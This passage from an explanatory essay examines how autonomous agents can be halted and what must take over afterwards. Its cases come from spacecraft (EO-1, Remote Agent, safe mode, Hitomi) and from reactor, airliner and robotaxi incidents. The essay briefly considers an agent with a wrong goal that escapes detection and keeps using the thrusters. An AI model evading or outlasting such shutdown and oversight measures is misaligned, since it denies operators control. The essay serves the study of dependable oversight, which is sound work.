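A successor can also protect the craft in a way that disrupts more of its mission. The agent opened the instruments' covers to take pictures and had to close them before the satellite turned, because sunlight could damage the instruments. In February 2005, SCL wrongly concluded that one cover had failed to close and sent the command again, which did no harm. If someone had killed the agent before it closed the covers, nothing described in the safety analysis would have closed them automatically. The flight software would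 have put the whole craft into a safe condition only once the satellite pointed near the Sun, interrupting its other work as well.

Tran and colleagues concede that fault protection is not foolproof, and they tried to keep the agent from ever needing it. Experts on each part of the satellite listed the hazards, and the team added every safeguard it could with reasonable effort. These would catch the agent's errors while it ran, and those in the flight software could also take over some of its duties if it stopped.

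### When operators and the agent got in each other's way

The most common faults in the EO-1 agent came from mistakes in its model of the satellite. On 15 July 2004, the agent was due to send stored images to Earth and then delete them. SCL did not turn on the radio's transceiver because the voltage and current readings were outside the required range. Those readings were valid only when the transceiver was already on, so the condition could never be met. The engineers had missed this because their test equipment had no transceiver, and its simulator always supplied readings for one that was on.

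Operators saw the warnings, noticed that the transmission had not begun and started it by hand. The takeover was easy because the satellite was in contact with the ground and the operators could send it commands without using the agent. SCL also would not delete the images until they had been transmitted successfully, so they were still there when the operators stepped in. The engineers then removed the faulty condition from the model.

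On 31 January 2005, a human intervention caused the problem. Several hours earlier, operators had arranged an unscheduled radio contact without going through CASPER, the agent's planner, and had turned on the transceiver themselves. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to be turned on only if it was off. This conflicted with the next planned contact, which began by turning the transceiver on, so CASPER deleted that contact.

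The operators turned the transceiver off when they had finished, which removed the conflict. But CASPER did not restore the deleted contact, because adding an activity so close to its start time was risky, so the agent did nothing when the time for the contact came. The engineers then removed the rule about transitions so that similar interventions would not cause later contacts to be deleted.

The operators and the agent each acted sensibly on what they knew, but the agent did not know that the operators' change was temporary. The same thing could happen whenever people take over one of an agent's functions and leave the agent in charge of the rest. This is particularly serious if the agent deletes a radio contact, because operators may need that contact to intervene again. EO-1 could expect another contact within hours, but Tran and colleagues note that some deep-space missions have contact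 only once every several weeks.

As on Deep Space 1, a diagnosis program would not have helped. Engineers began flying a new version of Livingstone on EO-1 in late 2004, but it was not running during these incidents, and its model covered the satellite's equipment but not CASPER or SCL. An agent may therefore be good at finding a broken sensor even though nothing on board can detect a mistake in the agent itself.

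### An agent with nothing beneath it

Engineers could remove both agents because older software still handled the essential functions. On EO-1, that software had run the satellite before engineers installed the agent. On Deep Space 1, the agent controlled only some of the equipment, and the flight software had its own fault protection. A new mission might not keep this separation. When an agent handles everything, a second set of programs looks like a waste of memory and effort, particularly if the agent has never failed.

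Remote Agent's design already went some way in this direction. Bernard and colleagues say the executive was responsible for fault protection for the whole craft and for putting it into safe mode when necessary. But the executive was also the part that froze, so on a probe that relied on it for fault protection, the missing critical section would have disabled both the agent and whatever was meant to take over from it.

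The craft could still have a timer that restarts the agent when it stops making progress. The battery in the earlier example lasts three hours, and turning the panels back to the Sun takes 30 minutes. If a restarted agent first had to make a plan, as Remote Agent's planner did, that could take another 90 minutes. This would leave one hour to detect the fault and restart the program, which might be enough for a frozen thread but would not help if the fault reappeared after every restart. A simple Sun-finding routine outside the agent would avoid the planning delay.

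People on the ground also become less able to take over as autonomy succeeds. Bernard and colleagues expected Remote Agent to reduce the need for radio contact and lower the cost of operations. But longer gaps between contacts delay fault detection, and a smaller team that rarely commands the craft may lose practice. Both effects make a successful takeover less likely, so an assessment of these savings should also consider how much harder they make it to halt the agent safely.

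More recent projects use a different kind of AI. NASA, for example, has reported that AI planned drives for its Perseverance rover on Mars. If a planner finishes its work before the vehicle moves, engineers can discard the plan and make another. The rover can stay parked in the meantime, as long as other software controls its power and temperature. Halting such a planner therefore loses little more than driving time.

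A language model that commands a spacecraft directly is harder to replace. For *LLMSat*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, Maranto (2024) built such a controller and tested it in the spaceflight simulation game Kerbal Space Program. The simulated probe explored Saturn's moon Enceladus in three scenarios: basic operations, more advanced operations and a goal that it could not achieve. Maranto found that the models of the time planned less well as the mission became more complex. Better prompting and a careful choice of how much authority the agent had over the spacecraft both helped.

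Language models have improved much since then, so his results are weak evidence of how well a current one would plan. How much control the model has still matters to whoever has to halt it. If the model only proposes activities and ordinary flight software carries them out, as on EO-1, the flight software can keep the spacecraft operating after the model is shut down. If the model directly controls power and pointing, designers have to provide another program for those duties before launch. A game is a low-risk place to test whether they have done so, because the player can reload after losing a spacecraft.

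Maranto's case for such agents is partly financial. He reports that operating OSIRIS-REx, a NASA probe that collected material from an asteroid, cost $283 million over nine years, and argues that even a 10% saving across active missions could pay for new ones. He also cites NASA's list of situations in which autonomy is most useful, including those where decisions must come faster than communication allows and those where a delay in controlling the craft would be dangerous. If the agent were switched off in these situations, a successor on the ground would also be too slow.

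His most extreme example is a probe exploring the ocean beneath the ice of Europa or Enceladus, with little or no communication with Earth throughout its mission. On EO-1, the flight software had to keep the satellite safe only until the next radio contact, when operators could repair the agent or do its work themselves. The probe might never have another contact, so if its fault protection shut down the agent, a simple program would have to take over, keep the probe powered and warm indefinitely, and either continue the exploration or abandon it.

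## Spacecraft records: what happened when normal control stopped

Most interplanetary spacecraft already have a simple successor to normal control, called safe mode, which takes over fairly often. Safe mode usually replaces a list of timed commands from Earth rather than an agent, but it takes on the same duties that would remain after an agent was shut down, so past flights give some idea of how replacing an agent could go.

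### From normal operation to safe mode and back

The process starts with a monitor, a small program that compares one measurement with a limit. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes monitors that respond only after a set number of consecutive bad readings. Suppose a monitor reads a sensor once a second, and one reading in 100 is wrongly out of range. Responding to every bad reading would cause a false alarm every couple of minutes, while waiting for five in a row would cause one about every 300 years if the errors were independent. A stuck sensor repeats the same error, so JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a summary of the laboratory's design practice, calls for a second, independent detection where a false alarm would trigger a severe response.

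Once triggered, safe mode cancels the craft's ongoing activities. It switches off the instruments and other nonessential equipment to save power. It then turns the craft to an orientation that should keep temperatures within limits, and connects the radio to a low-gain antenna. This antenna sends data slowly, but its beam is wide enough to work even if the craft points only roughly at Earth.

When these aims conflict, JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, receiving commands second and sending data third. Engineers can still send commands to a craft that cannot reply, but they cannot help one that can only transmit.

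The craft then waits, typically for up to two weeks, while engineers diagnose the problem and restore normal operation. Fault protection does not restart an ordinary activity that it has cancelled, so people decide when the mission resumes. JPL automates the response to a fault only if people on the ground could not practically handle it, or if it needs a response within the same two-week period.

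The craft therefore stays on throughout, but its scientific work stops. A simple program takes control of its power, temperature, pointing and radio contact, and then people take over from the program.

Safe mode has its own backups. It cannot run if the main computer loses power, which can happen when a short circuit lowers the voltage too far. To prevent this, the power hardware disconnects all non-essential equipment when the voltage stays too low for a set time. If the craft stops receiving commands, perhaps because someone accidentally turned off its receiver, a separate program called the command-loss response keeps trying to restore the link until a command arrives.

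Morgan notes that a spacecraft's main computer usually runs the fault protection for the whole craft. If designers also put an agent on that computer, one crash could stop both the agent and the fault protection that would take over from it.

### How often safe mode takes over

In *Modeling Spacecraft Safe Mode Events* (2018), Imken and colleagues at JPL used a database of 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), which discusses their work, gives a 60% chance that a spacecraft will enter safe mode within 200 days. If the risk were the same every day, a spacecraft would enter safe mode about once every 218 days, and about one in five would go a year without entering it.

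A single rate may not suit a given mission. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, looked for ways to adapt the models to a spacecraft's class, destination and mission length.

The rate of safe mode entries matters most for craft with electric engines. These engines use fuel efficiently but push so weakly that they may have to run for weeks or months. If safe mode interrupts the thrust, the craft slowly drifts off its planned path. At one entry every 218 days, a three-year journey would include about five interruptions. Designers must therefore choose a path that leaves time to make up for lost thrust, and a slow recovery can threaten the mission even if the craft is never in danger.

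The number of entries does not show how often takeovers succeed. The earlier cost example required a success rate above 97.5%. If all 240 entries had ended in recovery, and they were independent and representative, engineers could be 95% confident that the true rate was above 98.7%. With one loss among the 240, they could still be 95% confident that the rate was above 97.5%, but with two losses they could not.

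Such a database also leaves out occasions when a spacecraft should have entered safe mode and didn't. Most of these spacecraft followed commands that people had written in advance, so their history is little help in estimating how often an agent's reasoning would go wrong.

### Why the ground cannot simply take over

Safe mode is limited, but controlling the craft directly from Earth is also difficult, most obviously because of distance. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between them. Even if a controller reacts instantly, the command will reach the craft 6 to 44 minutes after the problem occurs.

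A signal takes well over an hour to travel between Saturn and Earth. Morgan gives the example of a valve on the Cassini probe failing to close after gas has pressurised the fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal measurement arrived on Earth.

Controllers also have to wait until they can contact the spacecraft, because many missions share the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network and a planet or moon may block the signal. While Clementine, a US military probe, was mapping the Moon in 1994, the Moon blocked its radio during some periods for 10 to 73 minutes on every orbit, according to Sorensen and Spudis in *The Clementine mission*.

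A spacecraft team can get more contact time by declaring an emergency. In 2009, the control system of NASA's lunar probe LCROSS mistook ordinary sensor noise for movement and wasted propellant trying to correct it. The team declared an emergency, which obliged other missions to give up antenna time (NASA, 2013), and LCROSS then had almost continuous contact with Earth. But a team can only do this once it knows that something is wrong.

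The problem may not be clear from the data. Engineers have to compare hundreds of measurements with old records and design documents, and a spacecraft in trouble may send those measurements very slowly. Clementine's radio could transmit 128,000 bits a second at its fastest and 125 at its slowest. At the slowest rate, it would take 17 hours to send what the radio could send in one minute at the fastest.

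Few people know a particular spacecraft well enough to do this work, and their number often falls once the busiest phase is over. According to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from JAXA, the Japanese space agency, the team controlling the X-ray satellite Hitomi shrank after the satellite's first days in orbit. JAXA's share fell from more than 20 people to more than 10, and the share from NEC, which built much of the satellite, fell from more than 10 to fewer than 10.

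Rehearsal can make a small team more effective. In 2006, Cassini's team practised responding to a tripped power switch that would leave the probe unable to send data. The fault actually occurred in 2007, close to a one-off flyby of Saturn's moon Iapetus. According to NASA, the rehearsal helped the team respond quickly and recover nearly all the science from the flyby.

### When safe mode would lose the mission

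A lander falling towards the ground cannot wait two weeks for instructions. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA report, cites JPL's definition of critical events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals. They include going into orbit around a planet and opening a parachute during a landing. During such an event, JPL ranks finishing the sequence above the safety of the spacecraft.

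When Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, it had to fire its main engine for about 96 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. Radio signals took about 84 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers would not learn that the engine had started until about 12 minutes before it was due to stop. Any command they sent then would arrive about 72 minutes after the burn ended.

Engineers also had little information about Cassini during its braking manoeuvre at Saturn. Before crossing the plane of the rings, the probe turned its main antenna forwards to protect itself from dust. Spaceflight Now reported that this would cut off its data for the whole manoeuvre. Engineers could still measure the Doppler shift, the change in the radio signal's frequency as the craft slowed down. They could use it to judge how well the engine was working, but not to diagnose a fault on board.

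Any rescue had to be automatic. Under the rules Morgan takes from Cassini's design requirements, a fault response can run alongside the current commands if the two don't interfere. If they do, the craft cancels an ordinary sequence and leaves it to ground controllers, but it pauses a critical sequence until the response has finished and then resumes it automatically. The craft can therefore replace a failed part during a burn without abandoning the burn.

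Safety comes second because an intact craft may be worth little if it misses its destination. Suppose reaching orbit is worth 100, flying past with a working craft is worth 10, and losing the craft is worth 0. Suppose also that during the burn there is a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 0.5% chance of a real fault that will destroy the craft unless the burn stops.

| Rule during the burn | False alarm (2%) | Real fault (0.5%) | No alarm (97.5%) | Average value |
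|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at any alarm | 10 | 10 | 100 | 97.75 |
| Never stop | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |

Never stopping loses 10 when the fault is real and gains 90 when the alarm is false. With these values, stopping is better only if real faults are more than nine times as common as false alarms. For a crewed craft, survival would be worth far more than 10, so stopping could easily be the better choice.

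Likewise, if an agent in charge of the burn misbehaves halfway through, safe mode may save the craft but lose the mission, unless whatever takes over can finish a burn planned in advance.

On 20 December 1998, the asteroid probe NEAR began the first and largest of the burns meant to bring it into orbit around Eros. The burn aborted almost immediately after the engine ignited, and NEAR went into safe mode. Less than a minute later it began turning abnormally, and controllers lost contact for 27 hours. *The NEAR Rendezvous*, a report on the failure, credits the onboard software with eventually stabilising the craft in its most basic safe mode. NEAR recovered without help from Earth, but by then it had fired its thrusters thousands of times.

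### Clementine: no halt

Clementine finished mapping the Moon in spring 1994 and left lunar orbit on 3 May to fly past an asteroid. Four days later, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire. The firing used up all the propellant and left the craft tumbling at about 80 revolutions a minute, according to NASA. The mission lost the asteroid flyby and a planned test of whether the craft could find and track a cold object without help.

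The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission* (1997) attributes the lost flyby to a software error. The team had built the craft in 22 months and launched it before writing and testing all the software. The computer crashed many times during the mission, and the operators were exhausted by the time they had mapped the Moon. The council thought that this lack of preparation may well have contributed to the loss. Sorensen, who managed the lunar part of the mission, and Spudis also concede that the team could not have kept up its workload much longer.

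Stopping the thruster would not have required anyone to understand the fault. Designers can fit the thruster with a timer, independent of the main computer, that closes the valve after the longest burn the mission allows. If the timer cut a good burn short, controllers could usually order the rest later. A burn during a critical event could not wait, so designers could set a longer limit for it in advance.

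Clementine's image processor could also serve as a backup controller, but something would first have had to cut the main computer off from the thruster.

About two weeks before the failure, Clementine also carried out an early test of autonomy, in which its software scheduled the steps of a mapping orbit. The test succeeded, and nothing in these accounts connects it with the loss. The failure is therefore evidence about the lack of a cut-off rather than the dangers of autonomous planning.

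### Mars Global Surveyor: an unsafe safe mode

The loss of Mars Global Surveyor began with an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy between the orbiter's two redundant control systems. Each system stored the angle at which to point the main antenna in an emergency. In September 2005, operators updated the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision. In June 2006, they tried to remove the resulting difference but wrote the correction to the wrong place in the computer's memory. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), this disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the emergency antenna angle.

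On 2 November 2006, a command to adjust the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. Fault protection wrongly registered the panel as stuck and put the craft into contingency mode, its form of safe mode. In its new orientation, one of the two batteries faced the Sun and overheated. The power software wrongly classified the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut short the battery's charging on each orbit. The other battery could not power the craft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

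People had very little chance to intervene. During a 13-minute contact that day, the operators received a series of alarms, but the data indicated that the panel was moving freely on its backup controller and that the craft was in no immediate danger. The operators called in engineers. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal because the corrupted angle had pointed the antenna away from Earth. The team declared an emergency on 4 November, when the batteries had probably been dead for many hours.

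JPL's design practice requires that a fault response triggered by mistake not endanger the spacecraft, though during critical events this is only a goal. Mars Global Surveyor did not meet this requirement. Its solar panel was not stuck, but the spacecraft responded as if it were, and that response ended the mission. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the programmed response did not check whether the spacecraft's orientation was thermally safe.

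A successor therefore has to check the results of its own actions. If a battery grows hotter after the craft turns, the program can try another orientation. Adding a sensor would not have been enough, because the power software had evidence of the high temperature and misinterpreted it. Designers also have to decide what the successor should conclude when two explanations fit the same reading.

The June mistake also shows that a successor can stop working without anyone noticing. A rehearsal in May 2006 would have used the correct antenna angle and given no warning of what happened in November. Operators who rely on rehearsals to estimate the chance of a successful takeover would need to repeat them, or at least recheck the stored settings, after every change that could affect the successor.

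NASA's review board also noted that the mission had cut its staff and budget over four extensions. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

### Hitomi: a fallback that made the spin worse

The satellite Hitomi had been in orbit for just over five weeks when it turned towards a new target on 26 March 2016. It determined its orientation by combining gyroscope readings with pictures of the stars. After the turn, its software greatly overestimated the gyroscope's error and calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour, slower than the hour hand of a clock, although it was not rotating.

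The control system tried to cancel this imaginary rotation with a reaction wheel, a flywheel that turns the satellite one way by spinning the other way. This made the satellite actually rotate. Hitomi's magnetic devices normally slowed the wheels by pushing against Earth's magnetic field, but they did not work properly with the satellite in the wrong orientation, so the wheels stored more and more momentum.

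The control system then switched to safe hold, which was meant to steady the satellite with thrusters. The thruster settings were wrong, and JAXA estimates that the firings made the satellite spin faster. The solar panels and other parts broke off. SpaceNews reported that investigators believed controllers had updated a setting after the satellite extended an instrument boom, and may have done so incorrectly.

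Ground stations had several short contacts with the satellite that morning. The times below are in Japan Standard Time.

| Time | Event or contact |
|---|---|
| 03:01–03:22 | Hitomi turns to its new target |
| 03:02–03:13 | Contact: everything normal |
| About 04:10 | The attitude becomes abnormal (estimate) |
| 05:49–06:02 | Contact: wrong attitude, low power, abnormal temperatures |
| 07:31–07:44 | Contact: wrong attitude, satellite in darkness, abnormal temperatures |
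| 09:52–10:04 | Contact: wrong attitude, low power in daylight, abnormal temperatures |
| About 10:37 | Parts separate from the satellite (estimate) |

The early contact ended nine minutes before the turn finished, so nobody could watch the satellite settle. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan's Hitomi Observatory* reports that the team routinely scheduled turns at the end of a contact. After the trouble began, controllers had 38 minutes of contact spread over three passes. The first came almost five hours before the satellite broke up, leaving enough time to send a command but perhaps not to work out which one would help.

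At 21.7 degrees an hour, Hitomi would have taken more than 16 hours to turn once. Such a slow rotation could eventually have deprived it of sunlight and power, but it would not have torn off the solar panels. People might have had time to correct the fault, but the fallback made it severe enough to destroy the satellite.

Hitomi carried Sun sensors that could have shown that its calculated attitude was wrong, but the control system did not use them to determine attitude. According to Spaceflight101, the spacecraft's fault detection didn't use them either. The safety functions relied on an estimate from the faulty software, just as a successor might rely on an agent's faulty records.

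JPL recommends that fault responses begin with the mildest action and escalate only if necessary. If a satellite is turning slowly and still has some power, the program might first switch off instruments and recheck the satellite's attitude with the Sun sensors. It could fire the thrusters only if the spin is dangerous or the battery is too low to last until the next contact.

### What the record says about halting an agent

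Safe mode exists mainly to handle broken parts, but none of the three losses began with one. Clementine's began with a software error and Mars Global Surveyor's with an operator's mistake. On Hitomi, JAXA considered a fault in the gyroscope unit or the control computer very unlikely. JPL's practice does not require automatic fault protection to guard against operator errors or sabotage, or usually against design errors. Its minimum assumption is that only one fault occurs at a time, but a single mistaken command corrupted two settings on Mars Global Surveyor.

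An agent with a wrong goal is more like a design error or a saboteur than a broken heater. A spacecraft could meet the usual fault-protection requirements and still have no way to detect such an agent or stop it from using the thrusters.

A missing halt therefore harmed Clementine, and faulty fallbacks harmed the other two craft. These three well-known losses do not show that fallbacks are the greater danger, because uneventful recoveries from safe mode attract much less attention.

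To learn how often a halt helps, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. They cannot tell from a log entry for a successful recovery whether safe mode saved the craft or responded to a false alarm. They would also need to count the times a controller misbehaved and nothing stopped it, including those that caused no lasting damage. Operators have little reason to record errors that corrected themselves, and they may not have noticed some of them.

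## Accidents and stoppages on the ground and in the air

After a crash or stoppage on Earth, investigators can usually recover the wreckage and the recorders, and can sometimes interview the people who tried to take over. Their reports can therefore describe a takeover in more detail than the records of a lost spacecraft can. Only the driverless taxis in the cases below are fully autonomous agents. The other cases involve a nuclear reactor and two airliners, but in every case something stopped, a task still had to be done, and a person or another system had limited time to take it over.

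### Heat that continues after a reactor stops

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Pushing control rods into the core ends the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are unstable and keep releasing energy as they decay, and nobody can switch off this *decay heat*. A standard approximation gives it as a share of full power:

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

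Here *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. The table assumes the reactor ran for a year. The last column applies to unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat in unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 88 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 15 MW |
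| 1 day | 0.47% | 6.5 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 3.5 MW |

More detailed calculations give a slightly higher figure for the first hour. Even after a day, unit 1's decay heat could boil away about 9 tonnes of cold water an hour. Unless someone replaces that water, the water level falls below the top of the fuel, which then overheats and melts.

Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running when an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The control rods went in automatically and stopped the chain reactions, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators started up to run the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Decay heat still had to be removed, but most of the remaining ways to do so needed electricity for pumps, valves or instruments.

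Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. Operators had been turning it on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was off when the power failed. Its protection logic also treated a loss of control power as a sign of a burst pipe and triggered a signal to close the condenser's valves. Closing them is safe when radioactive steam is leaking but dangerous when the reactor has lost cooling. With most instruments down, managers believed for hours that the condenser was working. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, later calculated that fuel damage began about four hours after shutdown. Fire engines did not start pumping water into the reactor until early the next morning.

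Unit 3 kept its batteries, and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam cooled it for a day and a half. Early on 13 March, operators feared that the last of these pumps would break, so they switched it off and planned to use a fire pump instead. The fire pump could supply enough water, but only at a pressure far below that inside the reactor, so the operators first had to release steam, but the batteries were too weak to open the valves. The reactor went without water for almost seven hours. A computer cluster must cut off the old machine before the new one starts, but equipment that cannot tolerate a gap also needs a test that the new controller works before the old one is stopped.

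At unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for nearly three days without electrical control, but workers did not have a replacement ready when it failed. The fuel in all three reactors melted. Stopping the reactors was still right, because unit 1 produced about 16 times as much heat at full power as it did one second after shutdown, and the flood would have disabled the same equipment if the reactors had kept running.

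### A switch that disabled two functions

At Fukushima, a flood disabled the systems that were meant to take over after the reactors shut down. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew stopped a faulty program, which also disabled some of their own controls.

The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The stabiliser, a small horizontal wing at the tail, helps hold the nose up or down. Pilots adjust its angle, or *trim*, with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning another wheel by hand. A program called MCAS can also adjust it, pushing the nose down if a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at so steep an angle that they could stall, or stop producing enough lift.

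Shortly after take-off, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right sensor read 15.3. MCAS relied on the left one. Ethiopia's accident investigators reconstructed what followed in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). In the table, a lower stabiliser setting pushes the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor begins to give wrong readings | about 5.6 |
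| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt, then disconnects after 32 seconds | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain uses electric trim for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain counters it with 9 seconds of electric trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew moves the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
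| 05:41:47 | Crew begins trying to trim by hand, without success | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | With the switches back on, the crew makes two brief electric inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | about 1 |

The halt worked, since the third MCAS command had no effect. But moving either cut-out switch disconnects both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim from the motor, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019). On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim, so pilots could stop it and still use their electric trim.

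The crew now had to raise the nose using the control column and the hand-turned wheel. Halting MCAS had not undone its earlier commands, so the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down. The pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The wheel was very hard to turn because the aircraft's high speed increased the force of the air on the tail. After about two and a half minutes, they turned the electric trim back on, which also reconnected MCAS. The aircraft hit the ground less than a minute later.

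Slightly more use of the electric trim before the halt might have saved them. In the preliminary data, the captain's nine-second input moved the stabiliser from 0.4 to 2.3 units, or about 0.2 units a second. At that rate, another 11 seconds would have returned it to 4.6, its setting before MCAS first acted. MCAS resumed about five seconds after each electric input ended, so the crew would then have had a few seconds to move the cutout switches. After an earlier 737 MAX crash, that of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, pilots had received instructions that mentioned in a note that they could use the electric trim this way before cutting it off.

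### Whether the crew or the design failed

The Ethiopian investigators mention only MCAS in their statement of the probable cause. Their contributing factors, listed in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, include Boeing's failure to provide procedures for MCAS in training or in the pilots' manual and its failure to answer safety questions from the airline.

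France's air accident investigators, the BEA, helped with the investigation and objected to this account. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* accepts the findings about MCAS but argues that the crew's actions also contributed, particularly before MCAS first acted. A stall warning began just after take-off, and the procedure required the crew to disengage the autopilot and the automatic throttle. The captain instead kept trying to engage the autopilot and left the automatic throttle on. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the speed rose until the forces on the column and the hand-turned wheel became unmanageable.

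The BEA also criticises the captain's limited use of electric trim. Crews in simulator sessions found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed, although they probably had a better idea than he did of what to expect. The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, contributed little, perhaps because he was overwhelmed. The airline had sent its pilots information about MCAS through an electronic document system, which could not show whether they had understood it.

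The two accounts disagree more about blame than about events. MCAS created the emergency, while the high speed left the crew less time and made the manual control less useful. But the crew also had false speed readings, a continuous stall warning and repeated ground proximity warnings, and they moved the cut-out switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. A takeover that requires two people to perform several steps in the right order under those conditions will sometimes fail, even if better training makes failure less common.

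### Taking over without knowing what the aircraft is doing

Air France flight 447 lost its autopilot although no program was misbehaving. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected itself at 02:10:05 UTC, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

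A co-pilot announced within about two seconds that he had the controls, which would be an excellent takeover by the measure many driving experiments use. The aircraft was flying level at a suitable speed, and holding the nose and engine power near their existing settings would have kept it safe until the airspeed readings returned, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed, and the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

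To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. The crew never did this for long enough, and French investigators concluded that they had not recognised the stall. The stall warning was misleading. The computer treated readings from the angle sensors as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned, which could make the correct action seem like a mistake. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

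The autopilot was right to stop flying the aircraft on readings it could not use. But it gave the pilots the controls without an explanation of what had failed or a safe setting to hold. The procedure for unreliable airspeed contains such settings, but the crew did not apply it, and neither co-pilot had trained for the problem at high altitude. Designers could have the autopilot hold a fixed nose angle and engine power for a minute, to give the pilots time to work out what has happened and take over. This would require the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation to still be working.

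### A fallback that moved when it should have stayed still

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a driverless taxi can stop on the spot, so its engineers must decide where it should stop. Stopping in a traffic lane may endanger passengers and other road users, so some cars try to reach the side of the road first. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi injured someone while doing this.

A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour.

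Engineers hired by Cruise to analyse the accident found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to move the car out of the lane after such a collision. A camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person under the car.

The trip had ended, and the remaining duty was to check around the car before moving it. The pull-over function relied on the software's incorrect assessment of the collision. A remote employee could hardly have seen the problem, understood it and sent a command in time, since steady acceleration to 7 miles an hour over 20 feet takes about four seconds. A rule that kept the car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian would have been safer here, although it would sometimes block traffic.

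Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the United States and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

### When many cars need help at once

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stayed still in places where they should have moved. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the power cut left traffic lights dark across the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

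Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software treats a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. The software recognised the dark lights, but each waiting car had temporarily stopped driving itself, and the staff who were supposed to help were busy with other cars.

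A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number they receive from the usual 10 a minute to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait seven and a half minutes. The queue would eventually stop growing, but partly because stuck cars do not reach more junctions and send new requests from them. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo does not give the number of requests or staff, or the length of the delays.

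The chance of a successful takeover therefore depends on how many agents need one at the same time. An operator who tests one car a day for a year might find that help always arrives within seconds, but those tests don't show what happens when a hundred cars need help at once. The earlier calculation, in which 119 successful takeovers were enough to show a success rate above 97.5%, assumed that the trials were independent, which they are not when cars face the same power cut and share the same staff.

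To clear the road, the staff may also have to free the cars in a particular order. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each request separately may tell a blocked car to proceed before freeing the car in its way.

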